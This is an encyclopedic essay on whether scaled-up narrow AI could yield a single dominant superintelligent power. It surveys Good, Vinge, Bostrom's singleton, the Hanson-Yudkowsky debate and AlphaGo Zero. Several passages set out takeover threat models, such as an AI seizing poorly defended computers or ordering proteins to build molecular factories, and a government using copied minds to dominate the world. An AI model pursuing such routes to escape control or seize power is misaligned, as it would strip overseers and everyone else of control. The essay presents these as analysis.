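# Whether scaling narrow AI systems could produce a single dominant superintelligent power

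## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of building AI systems. Since at least the late 1950s, writers have asked what would happen if machines took over that work completely and did it better than people can. A common answer is that machine capability would grow faster and faster until it far exceeded human ability. People who give this answer disagree about what kind of machine would start this growth. Some picture a machine that reproduces a human mind, and others a very large system that its builders assemble or scale up from specialised parts. Some in the second group add that this system, or its owner, would become a single authority that nobody could oppose.

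That last view combines two claims. The first is that runaway growth in capability does not require a machine that thinks like a person, because a large enough system of specialised parts would suffice. The second is that such a system would end up as a single controlling authority. Neither claim implies the other. A system could outthink everyone without holding any power, just as a brilliant research institute does not govern its country. And a government with unusually good drones and codebreaking software might dominate its rivals even if every program it owned was useless outside one speciality.

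### Terms

A *narrow system* is an AI system built or trained for one kind of task. It is narrow however well it does that task, so a chess program that beats every grandmaster still counts. A *general system*, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do nearly all the cognitive tasks people can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *superintelligence* for a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. This definition excludes both the chess program and a general system that only matches human performance.

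*Scaling* means increasing the computing power, data, model size or number of copies behind a system while keeping its basic method the same. A bakery scales when it buys more ovens and hires more bakers but keeps its recipe. An *integrated system* has many components that work as one, either inside a single model or through software that divides the work and combines the results. In a hospital, for example, the radiologist, surgeon and pharmacist know different things and use the patient's chart to coordinate treatment. A network of AI agents that has general capability as a whole, though none of its agents does alone, is called *patchwork AGI*. Scaling is different from integration, though people often confuse them. A bakery that grows a hundredfold still makes only bread. A hospital can treat many conditions because it combines different specialists, and it would not gain that range by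 hiring more surgeons.

*Brain emulation* is the strictest form of human-like replication. An emulation, or em, is a computer copy of a particular human brain that thinks as the original did. A similar example on a small scale is a laptop program that imitates a 1980s games console so closely that the old games play unchanged.

An *intelligence explosion* is a process in which AI improves AI, so that capability grows faster and faster. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often call the explosion itself the "singularity", though it helps to keep that word for the period of extremely fast change that an explosion would bring. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call a takeoff slow or fast depending on how long it takes, and local or global depending on how many actors share in it.

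A *singleton* is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its supremacy. A national government resembles one within its borders, where it can overrule any town or company, whether or not it was elected. In a *multipolar outcome*, several powers, human or artificial, can still check one another.

### Good's argument from machine design

The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. It takes up a few lines near the start of a long paper, most of which deals with memory and meaning in the brain. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasons as follows:

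1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones in their turn. The result is an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence falls far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

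The definition in step 1 requires superiority at everything, but the later steps use only superiority at machine design. They would still follow if the definition left out poetry, law and chess. An earlier version of the argument, in Good (1959), *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, requires less. In that version, the explosion begins once somebody has a machine "good enough" to use for designing a better one. Neither version requires the machine to think as its designers do. A machine that produced better designs by methods no engineer could follow would also start the process.

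It is harder to say how broad such a machine would have to be. Designing a better AI system may be a narrow speciality, or it may require wide knowledge and judgment about which experiments to fund. In the second case, the designer would have to be fairly general, but it still wouldn't have to be human-like. That part of the capability claim follows from Good's reasoning.

Good did expect the first machine to resemble a brain. He thought it would probably contain a vast artificial neural network and would learn, like a child, from reward and punishment. He based this engineering forecast largely on the brain's skill at recall and the enormous number of operations it carries out in parallel. His argument for the intelligence explosion does not rely on this forecast. He allowed that the first ultraintelligent machine might have no such network, and he declined to guess what principles later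 machines would use, since machines would be designing them. Even his brain-like machine was a composite, in which the network would control an ordinary computer and a large information-retrieval installation.

Chalmers presses the point further. According to a report in The New Atlantis of one of his talks, the general requirement is only that an intelligence be able to create one smarter than itself, and this takes an "extendible method". Muehlhauser (2012) quotes Chalmers's definition of that phrase: a method that people can easily improve, with more intelligent systems as the result. In the talk, Chalmers denied that brain emulation was such a method. A better copy of a brain is a more faithful copy, and a perfectly faithful copy is exactly as clever as the original. (An emulated engineer could of course still go and do AI research by some other method. The objection concerns copying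 alone.)

Step 4 is the weak step in Good's argument. He wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he gave no reason to think that improvements would stay within reach. Each one might be harder to find than the last, so the gains could shrink towards nothing even if every machine was better than its designer. The closest he came to supporting the step was to say that if anybody could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it was "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy an ultraintelligent one, but he offered no calculation. His dates were also wrong. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in the 1965 paper he put the odds above even for some time in the twentieth century. The argument doesn't include a date, so these errors don't refute it, but they are a reason to discount his "unquestionably".

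The 1965 argument also leaves open how many such machines there will be. It refers to the "first" one, but it would hold equally well if ten laboratories each built one in the same year. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that machines could act as a single machine because they could communicate far faster than a human committee, which relies on speech. With tight enough communication, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several". He wanted there to be only one in the end, under the control of the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would "presumably" decide to join up, which he called a possible route to world government. Good's single machine over everybody is thus a recommendation and a hopeful guess,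 and he does not explain why two machines that served rival governments would choose to merge, or why the governments would let them.

### Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway but thought Good had avoided discussing its worst consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge used "singularity" for the point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

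His paper lists four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, may wake up as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer may grow so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists may find ways to improve the natural human intellect. Three of the four keep human minds as part of the system, and none requires a copy of a brain.

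Vinge suspected that the routes through people were much easier than "pure AI", because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in human beings. He thought the Internet was moving fastest of the projects he recommended and might bring on the singularity first. His evidence was Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where administrators helped one another. Without that help, he thought, the computer systems of the day would have collapsed from their own complexity. Usenet is a fair example of a group that can do more than its members, but it falls well short of an intelligence explosion because it showed no sign of being able to improve its own design.

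Vinge came closer still to the idea of an assembled superintelligence in an aside, where he wrote that a strongly superhuman intelligence would probably be a "Society of Mind" with some very competent components. The phrase is the title of a book by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, who described a mind as many simple agents working together. Some of Vinge's components would be as capable as a person but do nothing except process signals. He gave no argument for this picture, and another passage in the paper counts against simple versions of it. There he distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that differs in quality. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed may live through a thousand years of dog life without reaching any human insight. The same doubt applies to a narrow system that gets more computing power but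 no new abilities.

Vinge's paper suggests that there would not be a single ruler, at least at the start. He argued that laws could not stop the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets it first. That argument assumes several competitors, each able to continue where another stops. He also expected superhuman minds to copy, merge and divide parts of themselves, which would make it hard to say how many there are, a difficulty Good had also found.

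### What counts as a singleton

The term "singleton", meaning a single ruler in the full sense, comes from Bostrom's short note *What is a Singleton?* (2005), which a philosophy journal printed in 2006. Bostrom defines a singleton's top-level agency as able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

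Many arrangements would count as a singleton. Examples include a democratic world republic, a worldwide tyranny, a superintelligent machine that nothing else was strong enough to threaten or thwart, and an uploaded human mind that enhanced itself and took over the world. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler in the usual sense. All advanced cultures might come to hold the same basic values. Or a moral code might spread because its followers are required to favour one another, as when traders deal only with traders who keep the guild's rules. Once enough people have joined, the rest are worse off staying out than joining. Bostrom would count such a code as a singleton if it were strict enough to coordinate the whole world. A singleton could also contain a huge variety of people and groups with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All these arrangements share the ability to solve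 global coordination problems, such as arms races.

Intelligence is not part of the definition of a singleton, so a world republic of ordinary people with ordinary police would qualify. A planet with five rival superintelligences would not. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, but he bases this partly on a long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nations and international bodies, which has nothing to do with AI. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because every larger unit so far has had rivals outside it, and the last step would remove them all. Anyone who thinks that AI in particular will produce a singleton needs a further argument.

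### The chain behind the strong claim

Spelled out, the claim that a system of narrow parts will grow into a lasting single power needs five things to be true:

1. Narrow parts, in sufficient number or suitably joined, yield general capability.
2. That capability then grows quickly.
3. One actor gets far ahead of all the others.
4. The lead becomes control over the others.
5. The control lasts.

Any of these links can fail while the rest hold. If, purely for illustration, each had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it had held, all five would hold about one time in three. The links affect one another, since very fast growth would make a very large lead more likely, so a serious estimate cannot treat them as independent.

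Combining narrow systems may never produce a general one. In 1962, Good wrote that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful", searching, translating and composing at great speed and transforming science and trade without an intelligence explosion. He thought a ceiling was unlikely, but he also suggested that a brain, natural or artificial, with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as some firms and countries are too big to run well. That concern applies directly to any plan to get general ability by adding components.

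Growth may be slow even where the capability is real. The research organisation GovAI describes the current form of Good's idea in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*: only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI, software copies could add the equivalent of millions more, and years of progress might then take months or less. The paper cites the AI company Anthropic's own measurement that its systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. That is a rapid rise, but it measures the share of work done by AI, not the speed of research. If the other 74 per cent took as long as before and the tasks had to be done one after another, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The paper's authors, who include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton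 and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accept that limits on hardware, work that resists automation, and diminishing returns to research could slow an explosion or prevent it, as the Greek news site InfoCom reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

Fast growth alone does not put anyone far ahead. If several developers use similar methods and start within months of one another, they may all speed up together, and the outcome stays multipolar. But the gap between them may also widen, because a few months' lead matters more when each month brings more progress. InfoCom reports that Hinton and his co-authors take seriously the danger that a small lead could grow into a decisive advantage for one company or state.

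A long lead is not necessarily a *decisive strategic advantage*, which means superiority in technology and other resources sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom argues that an agency with a decisive lead could use it to stop others from catching up. He also warns that trying to impose a singleton by force would have downsides and risks if opponents had significant powers of their own, and he says cryptography may make strong central control harder to establish.

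Control might also be temporary. Bostrom writes that a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable", but only if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop far enough to keep internal challengers from emerging. Without those tools, a power that had beaten every foreign rival could still lose its position to its own officials.

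## Hanson against Yudkowsky: copied human minds or one self-improving program

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated most of the steps in this argument on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky is an AI theorist at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. At the time, the institute hoped to build a self-improving AI itself. It later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a rapid rise in the abilities of one AI that keeps improving itself.

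Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that programmers could create it either by writing an AI directly or by emulating human brains. By Hanson's account, they disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written program would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1 per cent and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

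Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about both the capability claim and the claim about a single power. Yudkowsky expected a machine that doesn't think like a person to leave everyone else behind, while Hanson expected machine workers copied from people, none of whom would end up in charge. Neither man expected runaway growth to come from a collection of narrow systems. Hanson opened the debate with a thought experiment about such a collection, but both men rejected it, each for his own reason.

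### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky starts from optimisation, which he defines as the ability to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. Putting car parts together at random would almost never produce something that can travel, but engineers routinely build cars that do. Natural selection and human culture also optimise, and he argued that their products improve while the process that produces them stays nearly fixed. The cats that evolution produced did not make evolution work any better, and scientists build on one another's discoveries using the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. He called this fixed part the protected level. A few innovations, such as sex in biology and science in human history, changed it slightly, and he thought each of them began a new and faster era.

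An AI that understood its own source code would have no such protected level, so each improvement could make it better at finding the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If an investor spends the interest, the income stays constant and the total received grows linearly, y = m·t. Reinvesting it makes the growth rate proportional to the sum already reached, dy/dt = m·y, so the sum grows exponentially. A self-improving AI would have several such feedback loops at once. He expected it either to stall or to improve very rapidly, within weeks or even hours, because steady growth between those extremes would require returns to diminish in exactly the right way.

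Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom causes, on average, k further atoms to split. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi ran the reactor at k = 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994 it would have died away. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could cross a similar threshold after a very small change in its design.

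Yudkowsky also described how scaling alone might push an AI into rapid self-improvement. An AI improving itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or earn enough money to rent a great many. Ten thousand times the computing power might make it only ten times as fast, but every later improvement would run on all the extra hardware and so be worth more. He thought extra hardware matters when a program can already improve itself, so Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, would not have frightened him even on a computer the size of the Moon.

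Yudkowsky's scenario also needs a way to turn intelligence into control. He suggested that the AI could order custom proteins by post from ordinary laboratories and use them to build molecular factories. When Hanson doubted that a few proteins would be enough, Yudkowsky pointed out that ribosomes, the protein-making machinery in living cells, are already general factories that can copy themselves. Hanson replied that this assumed extreme intelligence, since a week-old machine would have to know how to turn a few proteins into an industry more powerful than the rest of the world. Ribosomes make the idea physically conceivable, but they don't show that a new AI could work out the details without years of experiments.

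### An economy of copied minds

Hanson thought brain emulation was the more likely route, but only modestly so. In 2008 he guessed that it would take two to six decades. Many teams would race to produce the first working emulation, or "em", which would cost far more to run than a human worker's wages. The teams would then cut corners in the software to bring the cost down, checking each time that the em stayed sane. Once an em cost less than the people it could replace, someone would start selling ems.

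The economy speeds up at this point because firms can copy skilled workers. A human engineer takes more than twenty years to raise and train. A trained em engineer can be copied as quickly as a very large file, and a firm can make as many as its computers will hold. Firms would assign their fastest ems to the most valuable work, including the design of better chips and cheaper ems. That would lower the cost of labour again, and the cycle would repeat. The whole economy would grow much faster even though every mind in it had roughly human ability. Yudkowsky objected that this was "just more of the same but faster", not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

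To estimate how much faster, Hanson looked at history. He saw long periods of steady growth separated by a few sudden changes to a faster rate, which came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He concluded from their timing and size that another change was perhaps already due. It would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to every month.

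An economy that doubled every month would be about 4,000 times larger after a year. One that grows by 3.5 per cent a year takes about 20 years to double, so growth would have to speed up about 240 times to reach monthly doubling and about 1,000 times to reach weekly doubling. Hanson described farming as speeding up growth roughly a hundredfold, and thought the changes that came with humans and industry were of similar size. On those rough figures, even monthly doubling needs a somewhat larger jump than farming brought, and weekly doubling a much larger one. Hanson saw a 25 to 50 per cent chance that this series of speed-ups would not continue roughly as before.

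Hanson meant the estimate to apply to whichever big innovation came next, whether or not it was ems. Yudkowsky objected that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points and an AI that could redesign itself could not plausibly both lead to a one-month doubling time. Hanson argued from history that if changes to the protected level mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought, human culture should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, yet the three jumps look about equal. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed that only such changes have large effects. He added that history showed what happens without an AI that rewrites itself, so it could not set a limit on what would happen with one.

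Hanson did not expect a single winner. News of a working em, a copied human mind, would attract enormous investment, and he couldn't imagine many ways to build one, so rivals would soon catch up. He found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leading country might at most dominate the world as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution.

Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought copying would make a single power more likely. A government could scan a few able and loyal people, test their copies exhaustively, and fill its server farms with them. Regularly restoring the copies from saved versions would keep their values from drifting. This workforce would be more united than any army or cartel has ever been. Shulman imagined it doing billions of person-years of research in a short time, then extending its control over the rest of the planet.

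He modeled the growth of such a project's knowledge as ds/dt = h·e, where *s* is its stock of knowledge in researcher-years, *h* is its amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. The number *e* rises with *s* because a project that knows more can build more efficient ems. If *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge grows exponentially, and ten times the hardware cuts the doubling time to a tenth. A government that seized a nation's computers would gain that speed-up at once.

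The same equation can be used to check Yudkowsky's view that growth must either stall or explode. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, knowledge grows with the square of time, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but growth never stops. If *e* rises with the square of *s*, knowledge approaches infinity in a finite time. A wide range of possible returns lies between a stall and an explosion, and nobody can say where a real AI would fall without measuring its returns. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 technical report, Yudkowsky came to treat the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the key issue. Good had left these returns out when he assumed that each machine would be able to make the next improvement.

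Hanson answered Shulman that profit-seeking firms would choose whom to scan by earning power, not loyalty, and that copies might quarrel as twins and political factions do. Shulman replied that Hanson's own scenario required a great deal of control. He imagined a million copies of one programmer learning that their skills are obsolete and that the owners of their hardware are about to evict them, which may mean death for an em. If the copies revolted, the human owners would lose their property, but if the owners could prevent revolts, a government could use the same methods to build a singleton. Hanson thought much milder measures would be enough, such as replacing obsolete ems gradually or letting other copies of the same mind own the hardware. He added that people in poor societies had often accepted terrible conditions without a totalitarian state.

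Hanson's comparison with twins is weak because twins lead separate lives from birth, whereas an employer could restore an em to the same saved state every morning. But Shulman's scenario also requires a government to get hold of a large share of the world's hardware and act before its rivals do.

### The UberTool thought experiment

Hanson's thought experiment about an imaginary company called UberTool begins with ordinary tools. Tool A "aids" tool B if people use A when they improve B, as a good lathe helps a workshop make better drills. Sometimes tools form a loop, in which A aids B, B aids C and C aids A. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while, which Hanson calls a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end soon. By his count, no more than three in human history were strong and lasting enough to change the growth rate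 of the world economy.

Hanson imagines a company, UberTool, that has found a promising set of tools and asks a venture capitalist for money to improve them rapidly. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements private and concentrate on tools that make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue this way until its costs are low enough for it to suddenly enter and dominate most industries. The prize is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify the investment. Hanson asks what would convince the investor that the chance is even that large.

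None of UberTool's tools has to be intelligent, and each can be useless outside its speciality. The company would get its breadth from having many tools and its power from improving them faster than anyone else could. This scenario comes closest in the debate to the idea that scaling up specialised systems could produce a dominant power.

Hanson doubted that such a plan could work, and his main evidence was the career of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and the team did so for years. In 1968 it showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, linked text and video conferencing, decades before most people used any of them. Engelbart never said that he would take over the world, but Hanson thought it hard to imagine a better placed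 team, since it had understood the most powerful invention of the century early and was using it to improve its own work.

Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. His tools had not made the team radically more productive, even at making tools. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen a demonstration of modern software. A useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. If this makes UberTool implausible, he asked, why should anyone believe that a small team of AI minds could do the same thing?

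Engelbart's history is an imperfect test of UberTool's plan, because he is only one case and did not try to keep his inventions to himself. But Yudkowsky agreed that the plan would have failed. He explained that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough," meaning that it helps people work but barely helps them invent better mice.

He made the point with a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. Suppose a compiler can make programs 20 per cent faster, and its owner runs it on itself. The faster compiler has time to find a few more savings, so the next version is 24 per cent faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8 per cent. The total gain approaches 25 per cent but never exceeds it, because each round adds only a fifth as much as the round before. In the reactor's terms, k is 0.2. He said Engelbart's mouse would have been a different matter if each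 click had raised its user's IQ by a point.

Yudkowsky thought k would be smaller still because a company gets most of its technology from the rest of the world, where perhaps a thousand times as many people are at work. If UberTool produces only 1 per cent of the progress it depends on, a tool that makes its staff 50 per cent better speeds up that progress by only half a per cent. UberTool could pull far ahead only if its tools took over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had been doing, which he expected would require a tool that was itself a mind.

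The two men rejected UberTool for different reasons. Hanson thought progress depends on a huge number of contributors, whom no small group can replace. Yudkowsky's reason leaves more room for narrow systems, because it turns on how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI itself. A thousand specialised programs that together did all the work of designing their successors would meet his condition even if none of them could do anything else. By Anthropic's figure, AI completes 26 per cent of the company's research, which is a rough sign of how far one company has automated this work, though a large language model is hardly a narrow tool.

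Yudkowsky doubted that narrow programs could ever do all that work. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of both men's predictions, quotes him on biological research. He said a machine could beat people at chess in its own specialised way, but a job requiring new hypotheses and long-range planning would need a system able to learn many other jobs too. If he is right, a company whose tools could close the loop would already own a general system.

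### Few large insights or many small ones

The argument about UberTool involved a more general question about innovation. Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone, and listed what determines how far the best product exceeds the others. One factor is how "lumpy" the design is, meaning how much of its quality depends on a few crucial choices. If a product's score out of 100 depends on a single coin toss, one firm may have a perfect product and its rival a worthless one. With a hundred tosses worth a point each, most firms will score between 40 and 60, and none will be far ahead.

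Hanson thought that most innovation was of the second kind. Insights probably follow something like a power law, in which a few help with a very wide range of problems and most help with very little. The rare large ones give a permanent advantage, but products depend mostly on the small ones. A competitor's lead also shrinks if information leaks, or if firms share standards or buy parts from one another. It grows if early winners can use their winnings to win again. Hanson used these other factors to explain history. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because chimpanzees could not copy the genes that built the human brain, whereas farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their neighbours could copy what they did.

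Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He also put much more weight on large insights, which he defined as knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, such as Newton's calculus. He argued that one advance can also lead to another, as in human evolution, where a series of changes in the brain each made the next more likely. Within a few million years, he said, the gap between humans and other animals was enormous, even though evolution itself had not sped up. Researchers who understood intelligence better than their rivals might gain a similarly abrupt lead, and so might an AI once it could do AI theory itself.

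Yudkowsky also used Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, to argue that self-modification achieves little without insight. Eurisko solved problems with rules of thumb and could revise those rules, including the rules for making revisions. It became champion at a war game about space fleets without having played a human before, but then it stopped finding improvements, even with Lenat's help. Yudkowsky thought this was because it made its changes almost blindly.

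Calculus isn't a very good example for him. Leibniz developed it independently, mathematicians across Europe soon used it, and it brought Newton fame but gave his country no lasting lead. Even a very large insight gives its owner an advantage only while others can't use it. Yudkowsky replied that people could not install an AI's better thinking methods in their own heads, so the old barrier between species would return. Hanson then asked why other AIs would not copy those methods. Their disagreement about a single winner depends largely on that question, and the later history of machine learning offers some evidence on it.

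### Szabo's case for many specialised machines

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist and legal scholar known for the idea of smart contracts, rejected the notion of a singularity. He argued that programmers have long been automating human intelligence in pieces, starting with arithmetic and later adding logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of exponential growth, but intelligence in general did not. He expected this pattern to continue because modern economies depend on extreme specialisation. Machines would be brilliant at one task and idiotic at everything else, and he thought that even if someone did build a general intelligence, specialised machines would soundly beat it in the market.

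He did not expect runaway growth, because growth that looks exponential eventually flattens as it approaches physical limits. The learning programs he had worked with succeeded only where a computer could simulate the problem accurately, as it can with simple electronic circuits. He therefore expected rapid progress in a few areas and slow progress in most. He saw nothing "singular" about that growth, or about so many different kinds of machine intelligence.

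Szabo's prediction about the market has been mostly wrong so far. Companies now sell the same language model to translators, programmers and lawyers, and it does each job well enough that many customers do not look for a specialized program. He was right about some tasks. A calculator is still better than a language model at long multiplication, so developers let their models use one. He is also right about limits, but they may be far above human ability.

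Szabo's argument counts against one giant mind, but much less against a single power that owns many narrow systems, because we can infer little about who controls the machines from how varied they are. A hospital's specialists do very different work under one management, and UberTool's plan was for one company to own all its tools.

### How the predictions have fared

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written soon after Google released its PaLM 2 language model in 2023, examines the debate for predictions that could be tested against the fifteen years that followed it.

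| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | Reviewer's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, the hand-entered database, a promising approach? | Yes | Almost certainly not | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, emulation or AI? | Emulation, narrowly | AI | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Can AIs easily share what they have learned? | Yes, as their designs converge | No | Hanson |
| Do improvements spread from one AI project to others? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
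| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Does an AI need the knowledge people have accumulated? | Very much | Much less, given the right design | Unclear |
| How many insights separate AI from human level? | Many small ones | About ten, perhaps fewer | Leans to Hanson |

Overall the reviewer gave Hanson a slightly better record, and computing power was a major reason. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even one from 1996. The reviewer replied that modern machine learning took off in 2012, when the creators of AlexNet, an image-recognition program, ran a much larger network than usual on graphics chips, and that most progress since had needed ever more computing power. One commenter disagreed, citing newer models that match predecessors ten times their size with a tenth of the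 training computation, which would be a gain from better algorithms. Both can be right, since a better algorithm may still need far more hardware than any desktop has.

The verdict on sharing drew the strongest objections, and it matters most to whether there would be a single winner. The reviewer noted that most developers had converged on one design, the transformer, and that they routinely reuse parts of one network in another. Developers can even combine two image generators by averaging their internal numbers. A commenter who would have given this point to Yudkowsky replied that averaging works only for image generators of that kind. Two language models can train on each other's output, but neither can simply absorb what the other has learned. Another commenter added that developers mostly discard old systems and train new ones from scratch.

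These answers are more compatible than they seem. As Yudkowsky expected, what one model has learned does not transfer easily to another. But people carry methods between laboratories, and a rival who knows the method can train a similar model, which is enough to support Hanson's argument that leads stay small.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about the value of human knowledge. In 2017, Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without studying any human games, as support for his view. Hanson considered it weak evidence because the program was narrow. The reviewer weighed it against GPT-4 and similar models, which learn from a large share of everything people have written, and left the question open. One commenter would have decided it in Hanson's favor. The same commenter also favored Hanson on the need for huge investment and for large projects that sell their output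 to the world, but favored Yudkowsky on how soon general AI would come and how general its designs would be.

Hanson's prediction about emulation has fared worst. He expected it two to six decades after 2008, between 2028 and 2068, so it isn't late yet, but AI has advanced enormously since 2008 and emulation still looks distant. The systems that overtook it fit neither man's picture, because developers trained them on the written record of human culture instead of writing their abilities by hand or copying them from a brain. These systems have much of the accumulated knowledge that Hanson valued, but their design owes little to the human mind.

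Much of Hanson's economic argument still applies if the copied workers are language models instead of ems. The em economy grows quickly because skilled labour becomes cheap to copy, and copying a language model that could do an engineer's job would have the same effect as copying an engineer's mind. His doubling times do not depend on ems either. The success of machine learning therefore weakens the case that very fast growth requires human-like minds.

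His case against a single winner is harder to defend. It relied partly on ems being people, with their own loyalties and quarrels. Copies of a trained model all start with the same tendencies, and their developer has far more influence over those tendencies than any employer has over a person's. Shulman's worry about a perfectly united workforce therefore applies more strongly to these copies than to ems, if the developer can make them obey. But the leaks that Hanson's argument relied on have continued, and the cost of training has favoured several large companies over the lone program in a basement that Yudkowsky feared.

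## Two narrow systems that were scaled up: AlphaGo Zero and language models

When Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008, neither could point to a narrow system that had improved at close to the speeds they were debating. Two have appeared since. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and within weeks could beat every earlier program. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next word of a text, and they now write software and help prove theorems.

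Developers first trained each system on one task and then scaled it up enormously. AlphaGo Zero learned only to play Go, while language models turned out to be useful for much of what people do at a keyboard. The comparison is mainly relevant to the capability claim, but Yudkowsky also used AlphaGo Zero as evidence for the claim about a single power, because one laboratory had got so far ahead of everyone else.

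### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to control more of it. A game can continue in far too many ways for a computer to check them all, so a program has to estimate which moves are worth considering and who is winning. DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, learned much of this from records of games between strong human players. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, four games to one.

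Its successor started from the rules and random moves. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program combines a neural network with a search. The network's behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, written θ. Given a board position *s*, it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

where *p* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and *v* estimates how likely the player whose turn it is would be to win.

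Before every move, the program searches ahead by trying out 1,600 lines of play. At each step along a line, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's initial probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The program therefore tries moves with a high P early, but the bonus shrinks each time a move is tried, so the program keeps returning to a move only if it leads to good positions. After about 0.4 seconds, the program chooses a move, favouring those it has tried most often.

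During training the program plays both sides. Let π be the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and let *z* be the final result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training software adjusts θ to make this quantity smaller:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, and the second penalises the network for giving a low probability to moves the search rated highly. The last term keeps the numbers in θ small so that the network doesn't just memorise its games.

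Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 tries to find, and the next search starts from those better guesses. This loop improves the program's play but never changes its learning method, which DeepMind's engineers chose, so the program still has what Yudkowsky (2008) called a protected level.

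Silver and colleagues trained the program twice:

| | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | About 3 days | About 40 days |
| Games against itself | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Size of network | 20 blocks of layers | 40 blocks of layers |
| Opponent | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online |
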